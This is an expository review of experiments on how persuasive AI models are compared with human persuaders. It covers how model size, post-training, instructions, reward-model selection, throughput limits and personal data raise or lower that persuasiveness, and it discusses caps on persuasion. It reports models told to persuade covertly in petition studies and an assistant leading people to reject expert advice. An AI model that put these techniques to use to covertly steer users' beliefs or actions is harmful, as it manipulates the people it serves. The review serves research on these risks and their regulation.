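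The weakest opponents were 132 ordinary online workers, who resembled the human persuaders in earlier studies. To find more persuasive people, the researchers held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people competed in 9,475 conversations, and took roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which positions to argue, received three weeks' notice, and did about eight hours of paid research. The researchers also hired 19 professional canvassers at £140 an hour, half of whom had held at least 10,000 conversations in their careers. The tournament winners, debaters and canvassers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

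| Human persuaders | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Each lead has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so none of them is plausibly due to chance. The canvassers did no better than the amateurs who had won the tournament. Perhaps the canvassers' skill depends on speaking to people face to face at their doors.

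The paper also gives the models' lead over the elite debaters as 6.0 points. The 4.6-point figure compares the debaters with the models' average over all three opinion experiments (about 12.9 points), while the 6.0-point figure uses the models' result in the debaters' own experiment (about 14.3). The 6.0-point figure is the better comparison because the researchers randomly assigned participants to a debater or a model within that experiment. The models evidently had a smaller effect in the later experiment with the canvassers, which lowered their average and suggests that their lead over the canvassers within that experiment was probably somewhat less than 5.9 points.

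A few people might be much more persuasive than average, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments. The best, a debater, moved people by an estimated 9.9 points, while the models averaged 13.9 in those experiments. The researchers had adjusted each person's estimate towards their group's average, because a mediocre persuader can look brilliant by luck over only ten or twenty conversations. Without the adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were above the AI average by a margin that would normally count as significant. If all the humans had been exactly as good as the models, about sixteen estimates would have been that far above it by chance.

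The models led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Their advantage was largest among people who started out opposed. It was 8.7 points for participants a quarter of the way up the range of initial agreement and 3.7 points for those three-quarters of the way up, who had less room to move. It was also larger for people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 for those who knew more). During a period of reflection, most people would know very little about many of the questions.

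The models argued only one side of each issue, so nobody can run the reversal test on these results. Part of the 13.9 points may reflect the merits of the proposals, which the debaters chose because they expected to argue them well. The merits are a weaker explanation for AI's lead over the humans, who argued for the same proposals. The models may have conveyed the merits better, or they may have been better at persuading people regardless of the merits.

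### What coaching achieved

When computers overtook people at board games, people studied the computers' play and improved. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the same would happen with persuasion. They had 43 of the elite debaters use a coaching tool for two four-hour sessions. The debaters could read the instructions the researchers had given the AI, practise against it, and see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

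The debaters then returned to the same issues with the same incentives. They wrote messages that were 19 percent longer and made 54 percent more checkable factual claims per conversation. Yet their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (uncertainty range −0.5 to 2.5), so the coaching may not have helped. The coached debaters had the largest effect of any human group, 9.7 points over the control group, but they trailed the models in the new experiment by 4.1 points. The two sides drew level only when the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed.

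Eight hours is not long, and a debater who practised this way for a year might get closer. But the debaters changed their style roughly as the researchers had hoped, and copying a few features of the AI's writing apparently gained them little.

Models have also been compared with the finished work of professional persuaders. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI against standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with a combined sample of 19,145. The models were more persuasive than the advertisements, although earlier research had found no advantage over normal campaign methods. Anthropic's Claude models did best. In the meta-analysis's combined calculation, older Claude models had ranked behind GPT-4, so these rankings do not seem stable across model generations and kinds of test.

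### Money and signatures

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations instead of opinions. They gave participants a £1 bonus and, after a conversation lasting about ten minutes, let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm whose team had collected £824,297 for this charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation would accomplish.

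In the revised paper, the AI raised the share of the bonus that participants donated by 21.3 percentage points compared with a control conversation, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6. That is an extra 21 pence per person for the AI and about 7 for the canvassers. The first version reported increases of 17.2 and 6.4 points. In that version, the AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave gave more. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers. The canvassers' effect was only just distinguishable from zero, so a comparison such as "three times as effective" is less precise than it sounds.

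*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. AI models tried to persuade each participant to sign one of several real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate page and agree to receive emails. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Neither experiment included human persuaders. The researchers compared their results with earlier petition experiments, some of which used face-to-face canvassing. The AI effects were similar or larger, but the earlier experiments differed from these in many ways.

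The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, the researchers gave models eight different sets of instructions, such as to supply facts about the issue, arouse emotion, help the person plan exactly when and how to sign, or lead them through a series of growing commitments. Supplying facts was among the best ways to increase support for a petition but the worst way to get signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Letting the model mix all the methods raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

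The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.18 across the eight approaches and 0.05 across fifteen combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment. Neither differed significantly from zero, but both estimates are imprecise. With only eight approaches, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The approaches also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any correlation hard to detect. The experiments are therefore evidence that opinion scores are a poor guide to behaviour, but weaker evidence that the two are unrelated.

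A further analysis suggests why the effects on opinions and on signing might differ. Opinions changed most among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose most among people who already had. The model changed the first group's minds and got the second group to act on what they already thought. An advisor could get many people to act on their existing views without changing any of their beliefs. During a period of reflection, it might raise turnout for a vote in one faction but not another, without breaching a limit on how far advisors move opinions.

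### How far an advisor resembles these persuaders

All of these conversations took place in text. People might do better in person, where they can use their voice, manner and standing, and models might do better with a voice too. Hackenburg and colleagues mention some evidence that the difference between text and other formats may be small. In recent experiments, political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than text, and attentive, non-judgmental listening did not make a video conversation more persuasive. Their software may also have held the human persuaders back, because it prevented them from pasting in prepared text or typing before the other person had replied.

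The human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, so the models' lead may not extend to friends, doctors or others whom the listener already knows and trusts. Nobody tested experienced politicians, salespeople or negotiators either. However, the comparison may understate how persuasive an AI advisor could be, since the models lacked the trust that comes with long use.

Researchers also paid for the participants' attention, which an advisor's users would give freely. A bigger difference from ordinary advisors is that the researchers told the models to persuade and, in the petition experiments, to conceal that they were doing so. The experiments therefore measure how far a model can move people when its operator wants them to reach a particular conclusion, not when the operator only wants it to help. Hackenburg and colleagues found that much of the persuasive effect had faded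 within months.

### What "human-level" persuasion now means

If "human-level" means the effect a skilled person has in a single text conversation with a stranger, public models have already passed it, and a cap at that level would require developers to make their products less persuasive. In the experiment with the coached debaters, the models would have had to lose about 30 percent of their effect to match the debaters and nearly two-thirds to match an ordinary online worker. A rule setting a cap would therefore have to specify which of these groups "human-level" refers to.

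They would also have to choose the task. A system could stay within a limit on how well it changes opinions and still be extremely good at getting people to sign things. Researchers have not yet directly compared AI with humans on that second task, and they have hardly measured other kinds of persuasion. Linch thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. He suggests that a persuader might invent new ideologies and religions, which a 14-minute conversation cannot test.

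The models' lead isn't enormous. They moved people about 4 points further than coached debaters, who moved them 5 points further than ordinary online workers. A listener would probably not notice anything uncanny. The results do not show that models are superhuman in Linch's sense, which means clearly surpassing people like Bill Clinton at what they do best. World-champion debaters excel at debating in front of judges, which is a different skill from changing a stranger's mind in a chat window.

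But the results do undermine the idea that capping general ability would keep persuasion within familiar limits. Plan A would stop roughly when models match top human experts at almost every task. The models in these experiments, which included ChatGPT-4o from 2024, were below that level and still out-persuaded champions. Advisors that reasoned as well as the best human experts would probably be more persuasive than any human these researchers could find, unless developers deliberately made them worse at persuasion.

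## What makes a model persuasive, and would a capability cap remove it?

To make an advisor less persuasive, a developer would first have to know what makes it persuasive. The main candidates are its size, its training, its instructions and the amount of text it produces.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments designed to separate these causes, with 76,977 British participants. Nineteen models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The experiments ended in May 2025 and the models are now out of date, but the differences between them still show what mattered for persuasion.

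### Model size

The researchers measured a model's size by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it on text. The smallest model, from the Qwen family, moved people by 1.2 percentage points. A Llama model with about 5,000 times as much compute moved them by 8.7 points. Across the 17 models in this comparison, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 points, give or take about half a point.

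That average covers two kinds of model. Among open models that the researchers had trained identically for conversation, the gain was 1.83 points per tenfold increase. Among models that companies had trained in their own undisclosed ways, it was 0.32 points, with a plausible range of −1.2 to 1.9. Size may matter less among the largest models, or differences in the companies' training may hide its effect. By outside estimates, Grok-3 used about twelve times the compute of GPT-4o, yet it moved people 9.1 points, while the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them 11.8.

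Among the open models, most of the gain came from scaling up the smallest ones. Moving from the smallest Qwen model to one with 23 times the compute added 4.2 points, while moving from the second-largest Llama model to the largest, with six times the compute, added less than one. Hackenburg and colleagues could not show that a curve fitted the results better than a straight line. Still, a very small model may fail to persuade mainly because it struggles to follow a conversation, and no realistic cap would reduce an advisor to that level.

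### Training and instructions

Post-training, the training a developer applies after a model has learned from text, shapes how the model behaves in conversation. OpenAI's August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o apparently differed only in post-training, and the later version moved people's views 3.5 points further. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, a developer would need more than a hundred times the compute to get the same gain.

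Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two ways of making models more persuasive. First, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This added 0.3 points, which could be due to chance.

The second method used a reward model, a separate AI that scores possible replies. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least twelve drafts, and the software sent the one with the highest score. This is roughly the team of speechwriters that Burtell and Woodside imagined. The method raised the persuasive effect of two open Llama models by 2.3 points on average. The smaller model has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), few enough that many people could run it on a laptop. Its effect rose from 5.9 to 9.0 points,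 about level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Commercial models gained only 0.6 points from the same treatment. The researchers suggest that these models wrote drafts too similar to one another for the scorer's choice to make much difference.

Instructions mattered too, and they take almost no effort to write. The researchers randomly gave models one of eight instructions. The basic one told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, and moved people 8.3 points. An instruction to supply plenty of facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points, or 27 percent further. Two techniques that psychologists have recommended did worse than the basic instruction: deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views before arguing) and moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own values).

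### The same instruction in different models

The information instruction has not had an advantage in every case. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave the same instruction, word for word, to seven newer models in August and November 2025. The models argued with Americans about a $15 minimum wage and about cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. The results are percentage-point rises in the share of people who took the model's side, so they are not comparable with average movements on a 100-point scale.

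| November 2025 | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

These estimates have standard errors of about two to five points, so most of the gaps in the table could be due to chance. The drop for GPT-5 is more credible because GPT-4.1 had shown the same pattern in August, falling from 17.1 to 12.7 with standard errors of about one point. Evidently, an instruction that makes one company's model more persuasive can make another's much less persuasive.

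General ability does not explain well how the models ranked as persuaders. When Grok 4 was released in July 2025, xAI reported that it scored 50.7 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. OpenAI's o3 had scored about half that a few months earlier. But Grok 4 was the weakest persuader of the four models in November, averaged over both instructions.

Chen and colleagues credit recent gains in general ability with making models more persuasive, and their data give this some support. Grok 4 took part in both experiments, so the other models can be compared with it. On the minimum wage, GPT-4.1 was 1.0 point behind Grok 4 in August, while GPT-5 was 3.8 points ahead of it in November. Claude's lead over Grok grew from 3.2 to 6.0 points between one version and the next, and Gemini's from 1.4 to 2.9. But a new version brings new post-training as well as greater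 ability, and nobody outside the companies can separate their effects. The task also differed, since the August models argued only against the higher minimum wage, while the November models argued for or against it depending on the participant's view.

### Holding an AI to human speed

The closest thing to a direct test of a human-level cap was part of the experiment with coached debaters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave some participants a model limited to the pace of an elite debater, with targets of 51 words per message and a 92-second delay before replying. Without these limits, the models averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second.

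The delay was easy to impose, but models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the requested length every day. If messages had run long so far, they asked for shorter ones the next day to bring the average close to the debaters'. The models' final average was 55 words.

The slowed-down models moved people 4.2 points less than the unrestricted models did. The coached debaters moved people 4.1 points less, so they effectively tied with the slowed-down models. The researchers had assigned participants at random, so the limits caused the drop. Limiting throughput therefore removed AI's entire lead over the best human group without changing the models' training or reasoning ability.

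The slowed-down models tied with champions, however, and their effect of about 9.6 points was still roughly twice the 4.7 points that ordinary online workers had achieved on the same ten issues in an earlier experiment. A rule meant to make advisors no more persuasive than an ordinary person would have to restrict them more.

The experiment also changed length and speed together, so its results can't separate their effects. Long messages may persuade because they contain more, and instant ones because they leave less time to think of an objection. A participant who waits a minute and a half for two or three sentences may also lose interest. On 100-point scales, people rated the slowed-down models 6.4 points less enjoyable and 6.8 points worse at making them feel understood. Ratings fell most, by nearly 12 points each, for how strong the arguments seemed and how much people felt they had learned.

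Comparisons between conversations and single messages suggest the same conclusion but are similarly ambiguous. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o changed people's views 41 percent more than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 percent. But Argyle (2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Conversations also usually contain far more than 200 words, so any extra persuasion may come from the amount of text rather than the interaction.

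### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think quantity matters because it adds claims. They define claim density as the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. "The state pension costs more than the defence budget" would count, but "we owe it to our grandparents" would not. An AI system extracted the claims from each conversation, and in 2025 its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

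In the 2026 experiments, the limits cut claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Messages shrank by four-fifths but claims fell by only two-thirds, so the models apparently fit more claims into a given length. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

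The relationship is logarithmic, so doubling the number of claims adds about the same amount of persuasion whether a persuader starts with five or twenty. The unrestricted models made about three times as many claims as the slowed-down ones and were 4.2 points more persuasive, which gives a rough estimate of the slope. At that rate, the coached debaters' 54 percent increase in claims should have added about 1.6 points. They gained 1.0, which is well within the margin of error. Coaching may have helped so little because, even with 54 percent more claims, the debaters still made far fewer than a model that could make dozens.

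According to UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), GPT-4 made more arguments than human persuaders and wrote eight sentences to their two. It also recommended specific vegan brands, used longer words, agreed with people more often and exchanged more pleasantries. Persuaders who do more of one of these things usually do more of several others, so a correlation across groups can't show which one makes them persuasive.

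The eight instructions in the 2025 experiments are better evidence because the researchers assigned them at random. These are the results for commercial models in the third experiment.

| Instruction | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with basic (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Supply information | 21.8 | +2.8 |
| Use any of the techniques | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | 12.8 | +1.2 |
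| Basic | 4.3 | 0 |
| Tell stories | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Show that other people agree | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Moral reframing | 2.1 | −1.8 |
| Deep canvassing | 2.4 | −3.5 |

Instructions that produced more claims generally persuaded more people, and Hackenburg and colleagues found an average gain of 0.30 points per claim across their experiments. But models that cited other people's agreement made nearly three times as many claims as models with the basic instruction, and were slightly less persuasive. A claim that 62 percent of the public supports a policy can be checked, but it gives the listener little reason to think the policy is good.

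The reward model fits the theory less well. Among the open models, it added 2.3 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would explain about 0.35 points, or 15 percent of the gain. The rest must have come from which claims the reward model selected, how the language model phrased them, or something other than claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that claim density explains 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across every condition they tested, and 75 percent among commercial models.

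Chen and colleagues found less support. They had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on ten strategies. The use of named sources and numbers had almost no association with how far people moved. Calls to action, such as urging someone to phone a state representative, had the strongest association. Challenging the user's position and admitting uncertainty or trade-offs were both associated with less persuasion. These are correlations too, and the causation may run the other way. A model is more likely to suggest signing a petition to someone who is already being persuaded, and to keep arguing with someone who isn't. Rating how prominent the evidence was is also cruder than counting claims. Still, if claims mattered as much in these conversations as in the British ones, some sign of it should have appeared.

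Even if claims do persuade, they might do so in several ways. Each claim might add a little weight to the case. Or most might have no effect, but a longer list is more likely to include one that matters to a particular listener. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without considering what is on it. Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data. In the first two, the advisor at least gives people reasons. In the third, people respond to the length of the list, so an advisor that could produce a long list for either side could steer them either way.

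### Confident wording and unspoken objections

A rival explanation is Claude's use of words of total certainty, which Liu and colleagues linked to part of its lead in their quiz. When they analyzed five features of the persuaders' language together, only these words had a reliable link to the lead, and they accounted for only about 1.4 of its 7.9 points. The estimate for total word count was larger, at 4.8 points, but so imprecise that the true figure could be zero. The researchers counted words without considering context, and they warn that the link with certainty may reflect some other feature of Claude's writing.

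The 2026 experiments did not support this explanation. The models used fewer words expressing total certainty than the human persuaders did, and controlling for confident and cautious wording did not reduce the models' lead. Confidence may help in a quiz, where a persuader has a sentence or two to argue for one of two answers, but it can't explain why models are generally more persuasive than people.

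The difference may also lie in the listener. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments he ran with S. Jung on matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Every participant talked to a language model that argued against their view, but the researchers told some of them that they were talking to another person. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, participants had rated AI as harder to persuade, often because they thought it had no real opinions or had fixed ones. People seem to have seen little point in arguing with it.

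This cannot account for much of the lead over expert humans, because the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. Some may have guessed, and the slowed-down models seemed 7.5 points more human on a 100-point scale. If people argued with those models more because they seemed more human, part of the drop in persuasion came from that rather than from the missing claims.

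An advisor's users would always know they were talking to an AI. If Tomaino is right, they would be more willing to give way to it than to a person using the same words. Limiting a model's reasoning would not change this, because the effect comes from what people believe about machines. The effect might be weaker on questions that matter more to people than when to exercise, or with an advisor that visibly changes its position.

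### Cutting training compute a hundredfold

Suppose a government tried to make advisors less persuasive by allowing them only a hundredth of the training compute. Take a model that moves people 10.6 points, the figure Hackenburg and colleagues use for the most advanced models of early 2025. If *b* is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute, the effect after the cut is

10.6 + *b* × log₁₀(1/100) = 10.6 − 2*b*.

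| Slope taken from | *b* | Effect after the cut (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 7.4 |
| Open models with identical training | 1.83 | 6.9 |
| Commercial models | 0.32 | 10.0 |

With the slope for all models, the cut removes 3.2 points, or about 30 percent of the effect. A post-training improvement as large as the one between the two versions of GPT-4o would add 3.5 points and bring the effect back to 10.9 points. With the slope for commercial models, the cut would remove almost nothing, but that slope is so uncertain that the effect after the cut could be from 6.9 to 13.0 points.

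The calculation assumes that a linear trend holds across models this far apart, and that a gain OpenAI achieved with a large model would carry over to a small one. It also compares a capped model with the extra training to an uncapped one without it. If both had the training, the capped model would still be 3.2 points behind. So a compute cap would probably lower persuasiveness at any given level of effort, but would not hold it at a fixed level.

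Comparing the two Llama models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment provides a check that does not depend on the line. The larger model had about fifty times the compute of the smaller.

| | Without reward model (pp) | With reward model (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller Llama | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| Larger Llama | 7.6 | 9.8 |

The smaller model started 1.7 points behind the larger one but gained 3.0 points from the reward model, which put it ahead of the larger model without the reward model. When both used the reward model, the remaining gap of 0.8 points could be due to chance.

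But the scorer that picked the smaller model's replies was a version of GPT-4o, which had about fifty times as much compute as the model it was helping. A cap would forbid this arrangement if it covered every model involved in producing a reply, but not if it covered only the model people talk to. Nobody has shown that a small scorer would work as well.

These figures can't reliably tell us whether a capped model would still beat the debaters in the 2026 experiments. The models there moved people 13.9 points, and subtracting 3.2 leaves 10.7, slightly more than the coached debaters' 9.7. But the 3.2-point reduction may not apply, because the later experiments used newer models, different issues and longer conversations, and gave every model the information instruction. Differences in experimental design can matter a lot. On immigration, Grok 4 had an effect of 18.8 points in Chen and colleagues'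 first experiment and 12.0 in their second, three months later. The model was the same, but in the second experiment it always argued against what the participant already thought, sometimes for the policy and sometimes against it.

A hundredfold cut would also be far harsher than Plan A, which would not reduce the persuasive ability of current models.

### What a cap would have to limit

Most proposals would cap reasoning ability, one of the four things "human-level" might mean, but limiting it looks like one of the weaker ways to reduce persuasion. The best evidence is for limiting throughput, because AI's lead over expert humans disappeared when researchers did this. The experiments did not test reach, since each measured the effect on one person at a time.

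Limiting throughput would make advisors less useful. A user who asks how a new tax would affect them wants more than 55 words and doesn't want to wait a minute and a half for the answer. People felt they learned less from the slowed-down models.

It would also be easy to get round. The slowed-down models made about 12 claims in a conversation, so a person who spoke to one every day would hear as many claims in three or four days as the unrestricted models made in one conversation. The slowed-down models also did nothing during the delay, whereas one of Kokotajlo's fast assistants could use 92 seconds to do two and a half hours' worth of thinking about which 55 words to send. The reward model's results suggest that this kind of selection can persuade people even when it adds few claims.

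A regulator would therefore also need to measure persuasive effect per conversation directly, and repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model's training or instructions. Testing only new models would have missed GPT-4o's extra 3.5 points, which came with an update to a model that OpenAI had already released.

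## Does knowing the person make an advisor more persuasive?

A government could limit an advisor's reasoning and speed to human level and still let it remember everything its user had ever told it. Persuaders have long tried to tailor their arguments to what they know about the listener. Researchers call this personalization, and political campaigns call it microtargeting. Two of the main experiments on AI persuasion seem to give conflicting results on whether it works.

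### Debating GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, paid 900 Americans to hold ten-minute text debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The debates took place between December 2023 and April 2024, so the model is now old. The researchers varied whether the opponent was a person or GPT-4, whether the opponent saw six facts about the participant (gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation), and whether people's opinions on the topic were typically weak, moderate or strong. They ran 50 debates for each of the twelve combinations. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

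Salvi and colleagues found that people whose opponent was GPT-4 with the personal data had 81.2 percent higher odds of ending up in closer agreement with that opponent than people whose opponent was a human without the data. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30 of every 100 people who debated a human ended up in closer agreement, the odds would be 30/70, or 0.43. Raising them by 81.2 percent gives 0.78, which corresponds to about 44 people in 100.

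The paper's other main figure, that personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time, is the same result in another form, because 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644. This figure excludes cases where the two were equally persuasive. No participant faced both opponents, so it is not the share of debates GPT-4 won.

| Opponent | Odds compared with a human without data | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
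| GPT-4 with data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only the first of these results is clearly different from zero, but the difference between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it could be due to chance. In their *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues estimate that the data raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7 percent, with a range from −2.9 to +127.6 percent. They had originally credited the data with GPT-4's advantage, but their direct comparison of the two versions contained a calculation error. They now advise caution about attributing that advantage to personalization alone.

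The human debaters may have gained nothing from the data because they had only four minutes to read the facts, decide how to use them and write an opening argument.

### Why a much larger study found so little

In their 2025 experiments on 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalized and unpersonalized versions of the same AI. They tried three methods of personalization. In the simplest, they gave the model the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it. In the second, they trained models on conversations labelled with this information and nine demographic and political facts. In the third, they trained a reward model to use all of this information when choosing among draft replies. Personalization added an average of 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect (plausible range 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point.

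The two results are compatible. The 81.2 percent figure includes whatever advantage GPT-4 had over people before it saw any personal data. Multiplying that advantage by the effect of the data gives the total: 1.219 × 1.487 ≈ 1.81. Only the second factor concerns personalization, and it comes from comparing two groups of 150 people. A gain of 0.43 points would raise the odds by only a few percent, well inside the range Salvi and colleagues report. Their experiment was too small to distinguish a trivial benefit from a large one, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 participants.

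Personalization may also have mattered more in the debates because Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose which points to make. Its style was much the same with and without personal data, and they suspect that the data changed which issues it raised. A model free to make many claims may hit on one that matters to the listener even without such data. If this is right, personalization would help most when an advisor has to be brief, such as when its throughput is limited.

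Other experiments on political messages have mostly found no benefit from tailoring. In 2024, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* reported that GPT-4's tailored messages did no better than its untargeted ones, even when it had more personal attributes to work from. The best argument for a policy may not depend on who is reading it, or GPT-4 may have had a poor idea of what narrow demographic groups believe. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, stressed that they had tested one model with one kind of prompt and that the result might be a lower bound. Two further experiments, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no evidence that microtargeted messages outperformed a single generic message.

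Personalization can look persuasive when a study has no unpersonalized comparison group. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes three experiments by Lin and colleagues in which personalization seemed to be the most effective strategy. When Lin and colleagues added a group that received unpersonalized answers, they found no significant difference between that group and the personalized one.

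### Flood barriers and drug stocks

Most of this research concerns political opinions, which people have usually formed before the conversation begins. Yazan and colleagues instead invented a decision about a fictional city, so that nobody could have a prior view. They asked 407 people in Britain whether the city should approve a budget that experts had recommended to cover the risks of a new flood barrier. An assistant built on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. With some participants, it used contextualization, explaining its points with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. With some, it was warm, using greetings, praise and emojis.

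The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. When either contextualization or warmth was added alone, people's confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less on a 100-point scale. Adding both made the assistant about as persuasive as the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references seem natural from a friendly assistant but jarring from a cold one. The analogies also made the answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget, which may have diluted the argument.

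None of this detectably affected what people decided. Between 54 and 60 percent of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, whichever version they used. Only 9.5 percent of those who had first rejected it switched to approval. Every participant talked to some version of the assistant, so the experiment cannot show how many would have switched after thinking again on their own. Still, an assistant that was polite but knew nothing about the user apparently turned many people against expert advice.

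A second experiment with the same model gave a very different result. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 American investors ranked the shares of three real but unnamed drug companies, discussed them with an AI, and ranked them again. The researchers assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings to argue for, in rotation and regardless of the participant's own choice. Every version of the AI received the participant's first ranking and their reasons for it. One version also received their age, job, income, household, location and values, and had to connect each reply to a concrete fact about their life.

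With those personal facts, 59.2 percent of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 percent without them. Matching the AI's style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect.

The researchers assigned the AI's ranking independently of the shares' merits, so this experiment has something like the reversal test built in. Any common movement towards the better shares would average out, leaving the AI's influence. To measure that influence, Rahman and colleagues added up how many places each company would have to move for the participant's ranking to match the AI's. This total can be at most 4, and its average at the start was about 2.65.

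| | Average gap at the start | Average movement towards the AI | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without personal facts | 2.67 | 0.98 | 37% |
| With personal facts | 2.63 | 1.48 | 56% |

Participants who heard the personal arguments said the AI had influenced them more, but they did not rate it detectably higher on trustworthiness, intelligence or correctness. A company that monitored only such ratings from its users could therefore miss the effect.

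However, participants also rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each company, and these ratings moved towards the AI's recommendation by about 27 points with or without the personal facts. Perhaps the facts affected choices between companies that seemed about equally good, without making participants more willing to invest. The sample was also small, and nobody invested real money.

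The two experiments differ in several ways, but the most likely explanation is that the personal facts were relevant to the decision in only one of them. Someone learns nothing about a flood budget from a gardening analogy. A person's age and income do affect which shares suit them, so these facts can be real reasons for a choice. But the AI found such reasons for all six rankings. Depending on the ranking it was assigned, it could tell a retired teacher that she needs a steady company because she has no salary, or a growing one because her pension has to last thirty years.

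People already use AI for such decisions. Rahman and colleagues note that since June 2026 ChatGPT has been able to save "financial memories" and use them to tailor its advice. In a period of reflection, personal facts would matter a lot for questions about what someone wants from work, family or faith, and less for questions about how many people should exist. But an advisor that knew which values a person put first could connect even the question of population size to those values.

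### What repeated conversations change

An AI given six demographic facts about someone is a poor model of an assistant that person has confided in for years. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) came closer by having 992 people ask an AI for advice about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One version of the AI remembered the previous conversations, another was given a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third was given no information about the person.

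Participants felt closer to the AI each day and found it more competent and useful, at about the same rate with all three versions. The researchers attribute the change to repeated exposure rather than personalization. No group went without AI for the week, so part of the rise could have come from something else, such as growing used to the questions. But if familiarity alone builds trust, removing an advisor's memory would not stop trust from growing.

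On the first day, people were less inclined to take advice from either personalized version. The version with memory had nothing to remember yet, so people were probably put off by its instructions to personalize rather than by its knowledge of them. The difference had narrowed considerably by the fifth day.

Memory may have had some effects of its own. The number of personal details people disclosed rose about 60 percent faster with the version that remembered them, although they did not describe these conversations as more intimate. In a task at the end, they also accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions for using a household object, but no more of its impossible ones. Akbulut and colleagues treat both findings as exploratory, and with so many outcomes, some would look significant by chance. If the first finding is real, people tell more to an advisor that remembers them, which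 gives it more to remember.

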